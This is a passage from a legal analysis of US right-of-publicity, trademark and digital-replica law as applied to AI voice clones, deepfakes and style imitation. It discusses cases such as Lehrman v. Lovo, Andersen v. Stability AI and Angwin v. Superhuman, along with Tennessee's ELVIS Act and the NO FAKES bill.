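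The claimant also has to show how the error affects its audience, and an experiment could test this directly. Researchers would show one group a chatbot's answer with the publisher's name and another group the same answer credited to an invented publisher, then ask both groups who wrote or approved it. The difference between the groups estimates how many people the name confused. To test for tarnishment, researchers would also ask participants how much they trust the real publisher. This would be better evidence than the BBC's hypothetical poll questions or the general psychological evidence that failed in the Jack Daniel's case. A dilution claim would also need a survey of whether the general public knows the mark.

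A local newspaper may not be able to afford all this. The cheapest useful evidence is a record of complaints from readers and customers who believed the false attribution, such as an email from a parent who bought the recalled lounger because they thought the Tribune had recommended it. A few such complaints would show that real people were misled, and a publisher can start collecting them before it decides whether to sue.

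## The right of publicity applied to cloned faces and voices

A voice actor or a shop assistant who owns no trademark can still have a right of publicity. It covers a person's face, voice and name, but usually only when someone uses them to sell something.

The right of publicity began with Abigail Roberson, who was not famous. A flour company printed her picture on thousands of advertising posters without asking her, and in 1902 New York's highest court held that she had no claim. *New York*, part of law professor Jennifer Rothman's guide Right of Publicity Roadmap, reports that the ruling caused such outrage that the state passed the country's first privacy law the next year. That law, much amended, is now sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law.

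### What New York and California protect

In New York, section 50 makes it a misdemeanor to use a living person's identity for advertising or trade without that person's written consent, according to the New York State Senate's *Right of privacy*. Section 51 lets the person sue. New York has no other right of publicity for the living because its highest court has refused to create one. California has both a statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, and an older common-law right that judges developed.

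| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California, section 3344 | California common law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Name, portrait, picture, likeness, voice | Name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness | Anything that evokes the person's identity |
| Which uses count | Advertising or trade, within New York | On or in products, or to advertise or sell | Any use to the defendant's advantage |
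| Must the defendant act knowingly? | Only for punitive damages | Yes | No |
| Minimum award | None | $750 | None |

The knowledge requirement matters when an impersonation is accidental. Suppose a shop publishes an unchecked AI-written product page that includes an invented endorsement from a real doctor. The doctor could seek damages under section 51 without proving that anyone knew about it. In California she would probably have to rely on the common law, which requires proof of injury.

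Neither state requires fame, but California judges disagree about whether a living claimant's identity must have commercial value, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California*. Some infer that value from the defendant's use of the identity. In Fraley v. Facebook (2011), a federal judge let ordinary users sue over advertisements that showed their names and pictures to their friends.

Money is a bigger problem for unknown people. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344* gives the claimant her actual damages or $750, whichever is greater, plus any of the defendant's profits from the use that her damages don't already count. To establish profits, she has to prove only the revenue, and the defendant must then prove any expenses to deduct. Punitive damages are possible. The winner, whether claimant or defendant, also recovers attorney's fees, so a weak claim can be expensive.

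The $750 is not awarded separately for each unauthorized use. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (Justia), a company had used a man's name without permission on more than 14,000 certificates of authenticity. The appeals court allowed him a single payment of $750, rather than $750 per certificate, which would have come to over $10 million. A person whose clone narrates thousands of videos could likewise be limited to $750 unless she can prove lost work or trace the profits.

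Since January 2026, a California defendant ordered by a judge to take down someone's likeness must do so within two business days of receiving the order, unless the order sets another deadline. This rule helps only people who have already found the defendant and persuaded a judge to issue the order.

The states differ most on how they protect people after death. California's protection lasts 70 years and covers people whose identities had commercial value when they died. Indiana's lasts 100 years. New York had no such right until 2021 and now allows 40 years. An heir there can recover at least $2,000, but only for uses that occur after she registers her claim with the state, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*. Where the person lived can determine whether the heirs have any right. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles, but her executors had treated her as a New York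 resident, partly for tax reasons. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that her heirs therefore had no California right.

### Human sound-alikes

In 1985, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could.

In Midler v. Ford Motor Co. (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that section 3344 didn't apply, because "voice" there meant Midler's own voice and the commercial used somebody else's. But it held that California's common law forbids sellers from deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

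Tom Waits, who refuses on principle to make commercials, won more. Frito-Lay's agency hired an impersonator to sing in his gravelly style for a Doritos radio ad. In Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld $2 million in punitive damages and $375,000 in compensation, including $200,000 for his distress and $75,000 for harm to his goodwill, professional standing and future publicity value. Listeners who recognized the voice would have thought he had abandoned his principles, so the award covered damage to his reputation as well as an unpaid fee.

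Midler's rule does little for a voice actor whose voice isn't widely known. A developer could also argue that a clone is just a very accurate imitation, like the backing singer's, and so isn't the target's "voice" under section 3344. A clone built from recordings of a person probably does use her voice, but California courts have not settled this. A federal judge in New York has considered the question under that state's law.

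### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, say that two anonymous buyers approached them on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Sage asked what her recordings were for, and the buyer told her that they were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside would hear them. She received $400. Lehrman's buyer promised that his recordings were for research only and paid him $1,200.

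The buyers were from Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration by subscription. Sage's buyer was allegedly one of its founders. The actors say they found out when they heard Lehrman's voice narrating part of a podcast he had never recorded. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It had also played Sage's real recordings alongside the clone in a pitch to investors. The actors believe Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. Lovo told their lawyers that it had permission and that neither voice was popular.

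The actors sued Lovo in May 2024. On July 10, 2025, Judge Oetken (2025) ruled on the company's motion to dismiss in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, so he assumed that the actors' account was true.

Oetken dismissed the claim for false endorsement, which federal trademark law allows when a company misleads the public into thinking that a person approved its product. He rejected Lovo's arguments that a voice can't be protected at all and that the actors weren't celebrities. But he held that a voice is protected only if it works as a mark, by identifying who is behind a product. Clients pay Lehrman and Sage for the sound of their voices, so the voices are the product and don't identify who is behind it.

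Oetken relied on an earlier case about photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar. Everyone recognized Ruth, but the photographs showed what the calendar contained, not who had made it. Oetken also worried that a newcomer who happened to sound like Lehrman could be liable, since trademark law doesn't require intent. The ruling has the odd result that a narrator who earns her living entirely with her voice has no federal claim, while a film star whose face sells perfume may have one.

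Most of the copyright claims failed too, according to *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, on Tushnet's blog. Copyright in a sound recording covers only exact copying of the recorded sounds, and nobody can own copyright in a voice, so a clone that speaks new sentences doesn't infringe the recording's copyright. The actors' claim that Lovo infringed by training its model on their recordings failed because they hadn't explained how training works or what it copies, but Oetken let them try again. Only Sage's claim over the use of her actual recordings in the investor pitch survived.

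The New York publicity claims survived because sections 50 and 51 don't require a mark or a copied recording. Lovo had three main arguments against them:

- New York amended its law on the dead to mention digital replicas, so the law on the living must exclude them. Oetken pointed out that New York courts had already applied the older law to visual replicas of living people, and nothing suggested that legislators wanted to undo that.
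- The voices belonged to fictional characters. Oetken held that an invented name doesn't excuse the use of a real voice, because otherwise anyone could avoid the law by renaming a clone.
- The actors had waited longer than the one-year limit for these claims. Oetken held that Lovo had restarted the clock by publishing the voices again.

Lovo's use of the voices in tutorials, promotional articles and an investor pitch was plausibly advertising or trade. The actors could also sue Lovo for breach of contract and for misleading its customers. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to whatever they made, but under New York law it couldn't grant rights in Lehrman's voice. A subscriber who used Kyle Snow, the clone of Lehrman's voice, in an advertisement might also be liable.

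The ruling offers less protection than headlines suggested. Tushnet asks how much of the actors' loss came from Lovo's advertising rather than the product itself, which she thinks New York's law on trade uses may not reach. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 51*, the statute also permits selling material containing someone's voice to buyers who will use it lawfully. Lovo could argue that this covers a clone sold for audiobooks. Lehrman and Sage also had an advantage most targets lack, because they had dealt with Lovo and had its promises in writing.

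Oetken had paused part of the evidence-gathering until he ruled, so his decision removed the reason for the pause. As far as public reports show, no judge or jury has yet decided whether the actors' account is true or what their voices were worth.

### Expression and the transformative-use test

A right to control every use of one's face would let politicians block cartoons and let film stars block biographies. California limits the right with the transformative-use test, which its supreme court adopted in Comedy III Productions v. Saderup (2001). An artist sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether he had used their likenesses as raw material for something new, or whether the likenesses were the main substance of the work. It found the drawing skilful but literal, so the First Amendment didn't protect him. Two years later, the same court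 protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villainous half-worm creatures.

Two video game cases suggest how the transformative use test might apply to AI. Activision lost an appeal over a game that showed the members of No Doubt as themselves, performing songs. Sega won over a character that resembled the singer of Deee-Lite, because the character had a different name and was a space-age news reporter. A voice clone that sings like the star it copies looks much more like the No Doubt game. A cloned face on an obviously absurd body might be closer to the half-worm comic book characters based on Johnny and Edgar Winter, which the California Supreme Court found transformative.

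The test works badly for satire, though. A satirist who makes a realistic fake of a senator wants the face to be accurate and puts the joke in what the fake senator says. If a judge looks only at the face, the satire fails the test. Right of Publicity Roadmap calls the test's results unpredictable and warns about a trial judge's ruling that a realistic portrayal of Olivia de Havilland in a television drama wasn't transformative. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2018.

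New York courts mostly consider the type of work. They usually treat films, art and reports on matters of public interest as outside "trade", unless the person's image has no real relationship to the work or the work is a disguised advertisement. The federal appeals court for New York used a similar rule to reject the publicity claim in Ginger Rogers's suit over *Ginger and Fred*. This approach gives satirists more certainty but gives targets of convincing fake films less protection.

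One old New York case, Binns v. Vitagraph (1913), helps such a target. A real ship's radio operator won against a film company that had dramatized his rescue work, using an actor to play him. Courts still sometimes allow claims over works that are largely fiction but presented as true, a description that fits deepfakes well. But those rulings are hard to reconcile with the many that favour expressive works, and the operator's image had at least helped to sell cinema tickets.

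### LeBron James and the Presley estate

On November 17, 2026, the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, the company behind a betting-research app called Bron, and its two founders in federal court in Manhattan. According to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), he alleges that an advertisement showed an AI-generated man with his face, voice and tattoos scrolling through the app in a locker room. The advertisement received about a million views. CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reports that he is suing over his publicity rights and trademarks.

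The right of publicity was made for this sort of case, since the defendants were advertising a product and, James says, did not have his consent. He plays in Philadelphia, but section 51 depends on where the use happened, and New Yorkers could presumably see the advertisement. His damages are easier to estimate than most people's because he says he usually earns tens of millions of dollars for an endorsement and has an exclusive deal with the prediction market Polymarket.

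James also alleges damage to his reputation. The fake James appears to consider betting on NBA players, which the league forbids its players to do. As in Waits's case, the advertisement suggests that he did something he had good reason not to do. His lawyers claim that the founders wanted a lawsuit because they expected the publicity to be worth more than the suit would cost. If they can prove that, punitive damages would matter more than the fee he was never paid. PlayVision removed the advertisement from its own accounts after James's lawyers sent a warning letter, but other people's reposts remain online.

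Elvis Presley's estate and the companies that control his music sued Suno, which generates songs from users' descriptions, on November 6. Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that the plaintiffs' exhibits contain nearly 50 recordings. The plaintiffs want damages, an injunction, and the destruction of unauthorized copies, including those in datasets. Suno says it blocks prompts that name particular artists and is strengthening its safeguards.

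Copyright may help the estate with the songs and with copies used in training, but as Oetken held, it doesn't protect a voice that sings something new. Although the estate sued in California, it relies on Tennessee's ELVIS Act to protect the voice. One likely reason is that California protects the dead only if they lived there, and Presley lived in Memphis. A judge will have to decide whether Tennessee law applies to a company that makes its songs elsewhere.

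### Registering a voice as a trademark

Some performers have tried to avoid the differences between state publicity laws by registering aspects of their identity as federal trademarks. The actor Matthew McConaughey has registered several short clips, including a recording of him saying "Alright, alright, alright". A registration is valid nationwide, and platform staff can check it more easily than they can judge a claim under state publicity law.

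But trademark law protects much less than a whole voice. Babe Ruth's daughters had registered his name for paper goods, and the court in the calendar case held that this gave them no rights over every photograph of him. In 1981 a federal judge refused to treat Presley's general likeness as a mark, accepting only an image of him singing into a microphone in one of his jumpsuits, because promoters had used that pose as a brand.

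On that reasoning, McConaughey has a good claim against an advertiser that copies his catchphrase, but a doubtful claim against one that makes his cloned voice recite a car's fuel economy. He would also have to show that the public is likely to be confused. The registrations are probably most useful as a warning to companies with lawyers, which were already the least likely to clone him.

### Fakes that sell nothing

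The athletic director who faked a principal's voice wasn't selling anything, so the principal would have no claim under sections 50 and 51 or section 3344. The principal might have one under California's common law, which covers a use to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise", according to Trellis' *Misappropriation of Name or Likeness in California*. Discrediting one's boss could be such an advantage. Judges have applied the common law outside commerce, as in 2009, when one let the singer Jackson Browne pursue a publicity claim over a campaign video that used his recording of "Running on Empty" against Barack Obama.

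The statutes protect candidates less. Section 3344 doesn't require consent for uses in connection with a political campaign, so an opponent can put a candidate's cloned voice in an attack advertisement without violating the section. A New York court would probably treat the same advertisement as a matter of public interest, although the candidate could argue that a fabricated confession isn't a report on anything. She would have a better claim in defamation if the fake damages her reputation.

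Someone who posts a fake may still make money from it, for instance through a share of a video site's advertising revenue. In California, that alone isn't enough for a right-of-publicity claim. The use of the impersonated person's likeness must be directly connected to the sponsorship or paid advertising.

Suing the developer is no easier. A general image tool accepts whatever photograph a user uploads, so a target would struggle to argue that it uses her face to attract subscribers. Lovo, by contrast, chose two voices, named them and advertised them. A company that attaches real writers' names to a paid feature, as Grammarly did with Expert Review, looks more like Lovo.

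Investment scams that use a celebrity's face are plainly commercial, so the right of publicity fits them well, but the scammer is hard to find. California exempts the owners of advertising media from liability unless they knew that the use was unauthorized, and federal courts disagree about whether Section 230 also protects hosts from these claims.

Legislators could drop the commercial requirement, but then a biographer or a comedian might need permission to portray anyone. Defamation and false light already cover many noncommercial fakes, as long as viewers believe them. An openly fake sexual image, like those users requested from Grok, usually falls outside the right of publicity as well, because nobody is using it to sell anything.

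## Imitation of a person's style

An AI system can imitate a person's style without using her face, voice or name. A user can ask for a dragon like the ones a particular illustrator paints, or a ghost story in the style of Stephen King. Copyright, trademark and publicity law do little to stop this, for different reasons.

### Why nobody owns a style

Copyright protects particular works, but not ideas or methods. Stephen King can therefore stop someone from selling a chapter of *The Shining*, but not a new novel about a different haunted building written in his style. Likewise, an illustrator owns the copyright in each of her drawings, but not in the thick outlines and round eyes she gives all her characters.

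A style rarely qualifies as a trademark. According to McCarthy's treatise, courts "have almost uniformly said no" to treating an artist's style as one. In Leigh v. Warner Bros. (1998), a federal judge in Georgia rejected a photographer's trademark claim because his photograph identified him as an artist, not any goods or services he sold. Judge Oetken reasoned similarly about Lovo's voice clones, holding that the actors' voices were the product itself.

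The right of publicity requires an identifiable person. Bette Midler and Tom Waits won lawsuits over imitations of their singing, but their voices were famous and listeners could mistake the imitators for them. A prose style seems to fall outside New York's statute, though California's broader common law might protect a style that readers closely associate with its author. The lawyer Nicholas Schneider warns companies in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (2026) that copying a recognizable writing style is risky even without the writer's name. That is sensible advice for a cautious company, but I know of no US court that has held anyone liable for imitating prose alone.

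### Genres and living artists

If a user asks an image model for an impressionist harbour, the result imitates a whole school of painters, so no one person has a claim to it. A painter could object if the picture nearly matched one of her own, but this seems to be rare. Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the pictures that appeared most often in its training data and found 109 near-copies, or about one in 3,200.

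The user might instead ask for a harbour in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a living painter of fantasy scenes. The name affects the picture because the model learned from captioned images, and many captions name the artist. But the user typed the name in private, and the finished picture may not include it. A user who sells the picture without mentioning Rutkowski probably hasn't used the name commercially, whereas selling it as a Rutkowski is ordinary passing off.

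Rutkowski has a better claim against a developer that uses his name to attract customers. He and several other artists have accused the image generator Midjourney of doing this.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt, an online art community with its own image generator. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case that October, including the right-of-publicity claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023). The artists' new complaint added seven plaintiffs and another defendant, the company Runway. Five of the plaintiffs brought two trademark claims against Midjourney in place of the publicity claims.

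The new claims concerned a list of 4,700 artists' names that Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted on the chat service Discord as "our style list". Midjourney had also shown users' pictures in a public "showcase" with artists' names attached. The artists called this false endorsement. Midjourney replied that it had said nothing untrue, since its software could recognize those styles. It also said Holz had explained that the names came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering.

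In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that the artists could try to prove that reasonable customers were misled. I think they will find this difficult with the list, because 4,700 names don't look much like a set of endorsements. They may do better with the showcase.

The other trademark claim comes closer to a claim over style itself. Trade dress is the overall look of a product when buyers can tell from it who made the product, as with the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. The artists argued that each of them had a distinctive combination of recurring elements and techniques, and that CLIP, the component that matches pictures with words and steers Midjourney towards what the user typed, worked as a database of their trade dress. Midjourney objected that the artists' descriptions were too broad and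 would give them a monopoly over common artistic features.

Orrick agreed that the artists had no rights over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". He let the claim continue because it combined more specific descriptions with the allegations about CLIP and Midjourney's use of the artists' names. He acknowledged McCarthy's view but preferred to decide the point on a full record. I doubt that the claim would have survived without the names, based only on the look of the pictures.

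Two claims that didn't depend on the use of the artists' names failed. The artists said that Stability had unfairly enriched itself by mimicking their styles and trading on their reputations. Orrick found that this claim was about the use of their works, which is a matter for federal copyright law, and gave them one more chance to rewrite it. The artists also claimed that training removed signatures and other copyright information from their pictures. They hadn't alleged that any output was identical to one of their works, which a close imitation of a style usually isn't, so Orrick dismissed that claim for good.

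The copyright claims over training survived, and they could be worth far more than the trademark claims. But even a complete victory would not give the artists control of their styles. A developer could pay other painters to lawfully imitate Rutkowski's style and train a model on their paintings.

The artists' lawyer Matthew Butterick wrote in *The end of the beginning* that Orrick's ruling only allowed them to start gathering evidence. That has taken a long time. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the court held the contents of the training data irrelevant to the false-endorsement and trade-dress claims. The caption of the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) shows that the number of plaintiffs had fallen from ten to eight by January 2026. Orrick then mostly granted a request from Andersen and moved the summary judgment hearing from November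 4, 2026 to February 17, 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersens copyright lawsuit the 1st filed v AI companies gets pushed* (2026). No court has yet decided, on evidence, whether Midjourney's use of the artists' names misled anyone.

### Writing advice under a journalist's name

Expert Review went further than Midjourney because it attached a writer's name to particular pieces of AI-generated text. Grammarly, whose owner is now called Superhuman, launched the feature in August 2025 for customers who paid $12 a month. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), a customer who submitted a draft saw messages that Grammarly was "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments such as "Sharpen the opening" then appeared beside the text under Angwin's name. If the customer clicked on one,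 Grammarly showed a longer suggestion "inspired" by her and a button to insert an example.

Angwin, an investigative journalist who founded the news organizations The Markup and Proof News, had not agreed to Grammarly's use of her name. She learned of it on March 9, 2026 from the newsletter of Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose name Grammarly had also used. Grammarly's other "experts" included Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and the late Carl Sagan.

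Angwin says she lost control over the commercial use of her name, for which Superhuman paid her nothing. She also says her reputation was at risk, because a customer who got a bad grade after taking the advice might blame her. Her newsletter post *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026) gives a worse example. For a news article about hospital websites sending private health information to Facebook, Grammarly suggested, under her name, replacing the factual first sentence with a story about a patient called Laura, whom Grammarly had made up. Most newspapers would fire a reporter for inventing a patient, and Angwin has said that it "could end my career as a journalist".

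Others had similar complaints. *Sloppelgängers* (2026), an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, reports that Expert Review credited Stephen King with advice on "lorem ipsum", the meaningless text designers use to fill a page. Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, said he had never in his career said anything like the advice Grammarly gave in his name.

Superhuman first responded by giving writers an email address where they could ask it to remove their names. Television critic Maureen Ryan (2026) objected in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* that this made the people Superhuman had harmed responsible for stopping it.

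### What Superhuman says, and where the case stands

Angwin filed a proposed class action in federal court in Manhattan on March 11, 2026, on behalf of herself and everyone else in the United States whose name Superhuman used in this way without consent. She claims that Superhuman violated New York and California publicity law and unjustly enriched itself.

Superhuman disabled Expert Review the same day. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized but called the legal claims "without merit". Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) reports that he said the company had announced the withdrawal before Angwin filed her claim and that few customers had used the feature. In an interview with Patel, quoted in Futurism's *Called Out*, he argued that anyone who uses a writer's work should credit her by name, and that this is quite different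 from impersonating her. Patel replied, "You just made something up and put my name on it."

The New York claim depends on commercial use without written consent, not on impersonation, so Mehrotra's distinction doesn't answer it. The words "inspired by" might make customers less likely to think she took part, but they aren't consent. Withdrawing the feature makes an injunction less urgent, but Superhuman had already sold it for seven months.

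Superhuman's best argument may be that it used the name only as a reference. A publisher can sell a handbook explaining how King cuts adverbs without paying him, and New York courts give wide latitude to informative writing about real people. But a handbook reports what King has said or done, while Grammarly's software invented new advice and placed his name beside it as a selling point.

Low usage matters more to the amount the writers could recover. Angwin's complaint says more than $5 million is at stake and estimates that the class has at least hundreds of members. If 500 writers each received California's minimum of $750, the total would be $375,000. The rest would have to come from proven losses, punitive damages or Superhuman's profits from the feature, which may be small if hardly anyone used it. Mehrotra told Patel that Superhuman is building a store where experts can offer their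 own AI agents and keep 70% of the revenue. That could help the writers because it is some evidence of what a willing expert would charge.

The national class could also be harder to manage as a single case. Angwin applies California's common law to writers in every state, presumably because Superhuman has its headquarters in San Francisco. But Schneider says most courts apply the law of the state where the person lives. If the judge does the same, he may have to treat a writer in Ohio separately from one in Los Angeles.

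Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John Koeltl as the judge. As far as public reports show, by early December 2026 he had not ruled on the claims and Superhuman had not settled.

### Whether the law should protect style

The main argument for protecting a person's style is economic. A publisher who wants a cover that looks like Rutkowski's work no longer needs to hire Rutkowski. Human imitators have always competed with him, but an image model can produce a dragon in seconds instead of days. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* calls AI knockoffs in an author's style a severe threat to the writing profession, and says unlicensed uses take away income authors could earn by licensing their work for AI products.

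Imitations can also mislead people into thinking that the artist made them. Even when nobody is misled, they can weaken a distinctive style, much as blurring weakens a trademark. An illustrator may get commissions because art directors recognize her drawings at a glance. If thousands of AI-generated pictures look like hers, that recognition is worth less.

The usual argument against protecting style is that artists learn by imitating one another. A legislature could address this by restricting only AI systems, though many artists now use AI themselves. Defining where a style begins and ends is harder. King learned from earlier horror writers, and many cartoonists drew simple figures before Andersen did. A judge would have to decide how many features an imitator may borrow and which artist had them first. In Andersen's case, the plaintiffs struggled to describe their trade dress in a way that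 didn't also describe other people's work.

Style rights could also hurt the artists they are meant to help. Film studios would claim their house styles, and they can afford to sue an independent animator whose characters look similar. Copyright expires, but trademark protection can last as long as the owner keeps using the mark. I think these problems outweigh the benefits, but that doesn't help an illustrator who has lost half her commissions.

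### Banning the use of the name

A narrower rule would bar companies from using a living person's name to advertise an AI feature, or putting it on the feature's output, without her consent. This would have stopped Expert Review and probably Midjourney's style list, without requiring judges to define a style. People would still be free to discuss an artist or compare a picture with her work.

New York's publicity law may already forbid much of this imitation. In a New York Times article quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Angwin says that at least 25 states have similar statutes. She and the Authors Guild want a federal law so that writers' rights don't depend on where they live. The Guild has also asked Congress to make the NO FAKES bill on digital replicas cover names.

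Legislators could go further and require developers to block artists' names in prompts, as Suno says it does for musicians. Users could get around this by describing the style or by uploading an example to Midjourney or another generator that accepts pictures as prompts. A block would also stop a student from asking how Rutkowski lights a scene, unless the developer could reliably tell questions about an artist's work from requests to imitate it.

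A ban on using names would address most of Angwin's complaint, because she objects to advice she never gave appearing under her name. It would help illustrators and novelists who lose work to imitations much less. Newton, whose newsletter prompted the lawsuit, wrote that "Grammarly just had the bad manners to put my name on it", and that the bigger problem is the invisible use of writers' work. Mehrotra said that Expert Review got its experts' names from popular language models, and that anyone could get the same help by asking a chatbot. Superhuman could therefore offer similar advice without names, and the writers it drew on would have no easy way to find out.

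## New US laws on digital replicas

Publicity law mostly applies to people who use someone's face or voice to sell something. Since 2024, several states have passed laws specifically about digital replicas, some of which cover noncommercial fakes or companies that supply the tools. The Senate is considering a national version, the NO FAKES bill. It would cover openly fake images like the ones Grok users requested, which defamation and publicity law mostly don't cover.

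### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee passed a right-of-publicity statute in 1984, after years of lawsuits over who could sell Elvis Presley's image. It protected names, photographs and likenesses in advertising, but not voices. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, which took effect on July 1, 2024, added voices. It defines a voice as a sound readily identifiable with a particular individual, whether it is real or simulated. A defendant in Tennessee therefore can't escape liability under the statute by showing that the recorded voice belongs to someone else, as Ford did under California's statute.

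The Act also forbids publishing, performing or otherwise making available to the public a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person didn't authorize it, even if the defendant isn't advertising anything. If the principal in the faked recording lived in Tennessee, he could sue without proving that listeners believed it or that the athletic director made money from it. The target of a fake video may have more trouble, because the statute defines "likeness" as the use of a person's image for commercial purposes.

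Toolmakers are liable too if the "primary purpose or function" of their technology is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. A website that offers only cloned celebrity voices plainly fits. A general voice-cloning service is a harder case because many customers clone their own voices, and the company will argue that this is its primary purpose. An image generator that can draw anything almost certainly falls outside the rule.

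A successful claimant can get an injunction and recover proven losses and the defendant's profits, but the Act sets no minimum award, so the principal might get very little money. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them, which gives signed singers a well-funded ally that voice actors don't have.

The Act exempts news, criticism, satire, parody, and films that portray a real person without passing themselves off as authentic recordings, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use. The exemption therefore adds little to the protection a satirist already has under the Constitution, and he may have to argue a constitutional case to find out how far that protection extends.

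### Johnny Cash and the tribute singer

The best-known suit under the ELVIS Act concerns a human singer. In November 2025, the trust that controls Johnny Cash's rights sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville over an advertisement shown during college football games. The advertisement's singer, Shawn Barker, performs a Cash tribute show. The trust alleges that he sounds like Cash and that Coca-Cola never asked for a licence.

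Cash died in 2003, but Tennessee protects a person's identity for ten years after death and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially. The trust's main advantage is that the law covers a "simulation" of a voice, a word that isn't limited to computer-generated ones. Coca-Cola can reply that legislators were worried about AI, and that Barker was singing with his own voice.

I think the trust has the better reading of the text, and the use is commercial, much like Ford's use of Bette Midler's backing singer. But the same definition applies to the Act's ban on unauthorized performances, which has no advertising requirement. If that definition covers human imitation, a tribute singer at a county fair could be breaking the law unless the First Amendment protects him. A court could avoid that result by deciding the Cash case only under the Act's advertising rule.

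The Presley estate's suit against Suno will test how the Act applies to AI tools. The estate will probably have to show either that Suno makes Presley's voice available to the public when a user asks for a song, or that the primary function of Suno's software is to imitate real singers without permission. Suno's block on artists' names should help the company on the second point.

### California, Illinois and New York

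California, Illinois and New York have written narrower laws, which regulate contracts in which performers agree to replicas. These laws make a clause unenforceable only if it allows a replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union representing her. A vague clause can therefore still bind an actor who had a lawyer. These laws would not have helped Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage against Lovo, because they say they never agreed to a clone.

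| | Tennessee | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the replica rules cover | Real or simulated voices, photographs and likenesses | Highly realistic computer-generated replicas of the dead in films, recordings and similar works | Computer-made replicas of the living or dead in sound recordings and audiovisual works | Computer-generated replicas of dead performers |
| Whose consent | The individual or heirs | Heirs, plus the contract rules for living performers | The individual or heirs, plus the contract rules | Heirs, plus the contract rules for living performers |
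| Protection after death | 10 years, then while in commercial use | 70 years | 50 years | 40 years |
| Toolmakers | Liable if unauthorized replicas are the tool's primary purpose or function | No special rule | Liable for knowingly helping someone else's violation | No special rule |
| Minimum award | None | $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Since January 2025, heirs in California have been able to object to a realistic digital replica of a dead person in an expressive work, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. This fills a gap in an older statute that mainly concerned merchandise and advertising. In January 2024, a podcast released an hour of new comedy in an imitation of the late comedian George Carlin's voice, telling listeners at the start that it wasn't him. Carlin's estate sued, and the podcast soon settled and took the special down, but it could have argued that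 the older statute didn't cover a comedy special.

Of the three states' laws, Illinois's is the most useful to a living person because it bans anyone from knowingly distributing an unauthorized replica, even if they aren't selling anything. In California and New York, most living targets still have to rely on older publicity statutes.

Since June 2026, New York has also required advertisers to tell viewers when an ad uses a "synthetic performer". The statute defines this as a performer who is not recognizable as any real performer, so the rule does not help a person whose face an advertiser has copied. CyberScoop's *Congress tees up No FAKES Act, aiming at AI-generated deepfakes* nevertheless describes it as a rule about deepfakes in advertisements.

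### Who would hold the right under the NO FAKES bill

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, S. 4591, in May 2026 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and 14 other senators. It is the fourth version of the proposal in about three years, counting a 2023 draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended and approved the bill on June 18.

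The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives every individual, regardless of fame or commercial value, the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica must be newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. It must also show a performance or appearance that never happened, or materially change the character of one that did.

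The definition excludes names, written quotations, artistic styles and trademarks, so the bill would not help Julia Angwin or a newspaper credited with an invented article. It would not cover Coca-Cola's tribute singer either, because his voice is not computer-generated.

A person can't sell the right outright while she is alive, and the committee added that she can't lose it through bankruptcy or to creditors. She can license it for up to ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For a child, the limit is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends when the child turns 18. Union agreements that deal with replicas are exempt from these limits. Unlike the state contract rules, the bill requires a specific description even if the performer had a lawyer. But after a licence expires, a company can keep using the replicas it made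 under that licence, as long as it follows the original terms.

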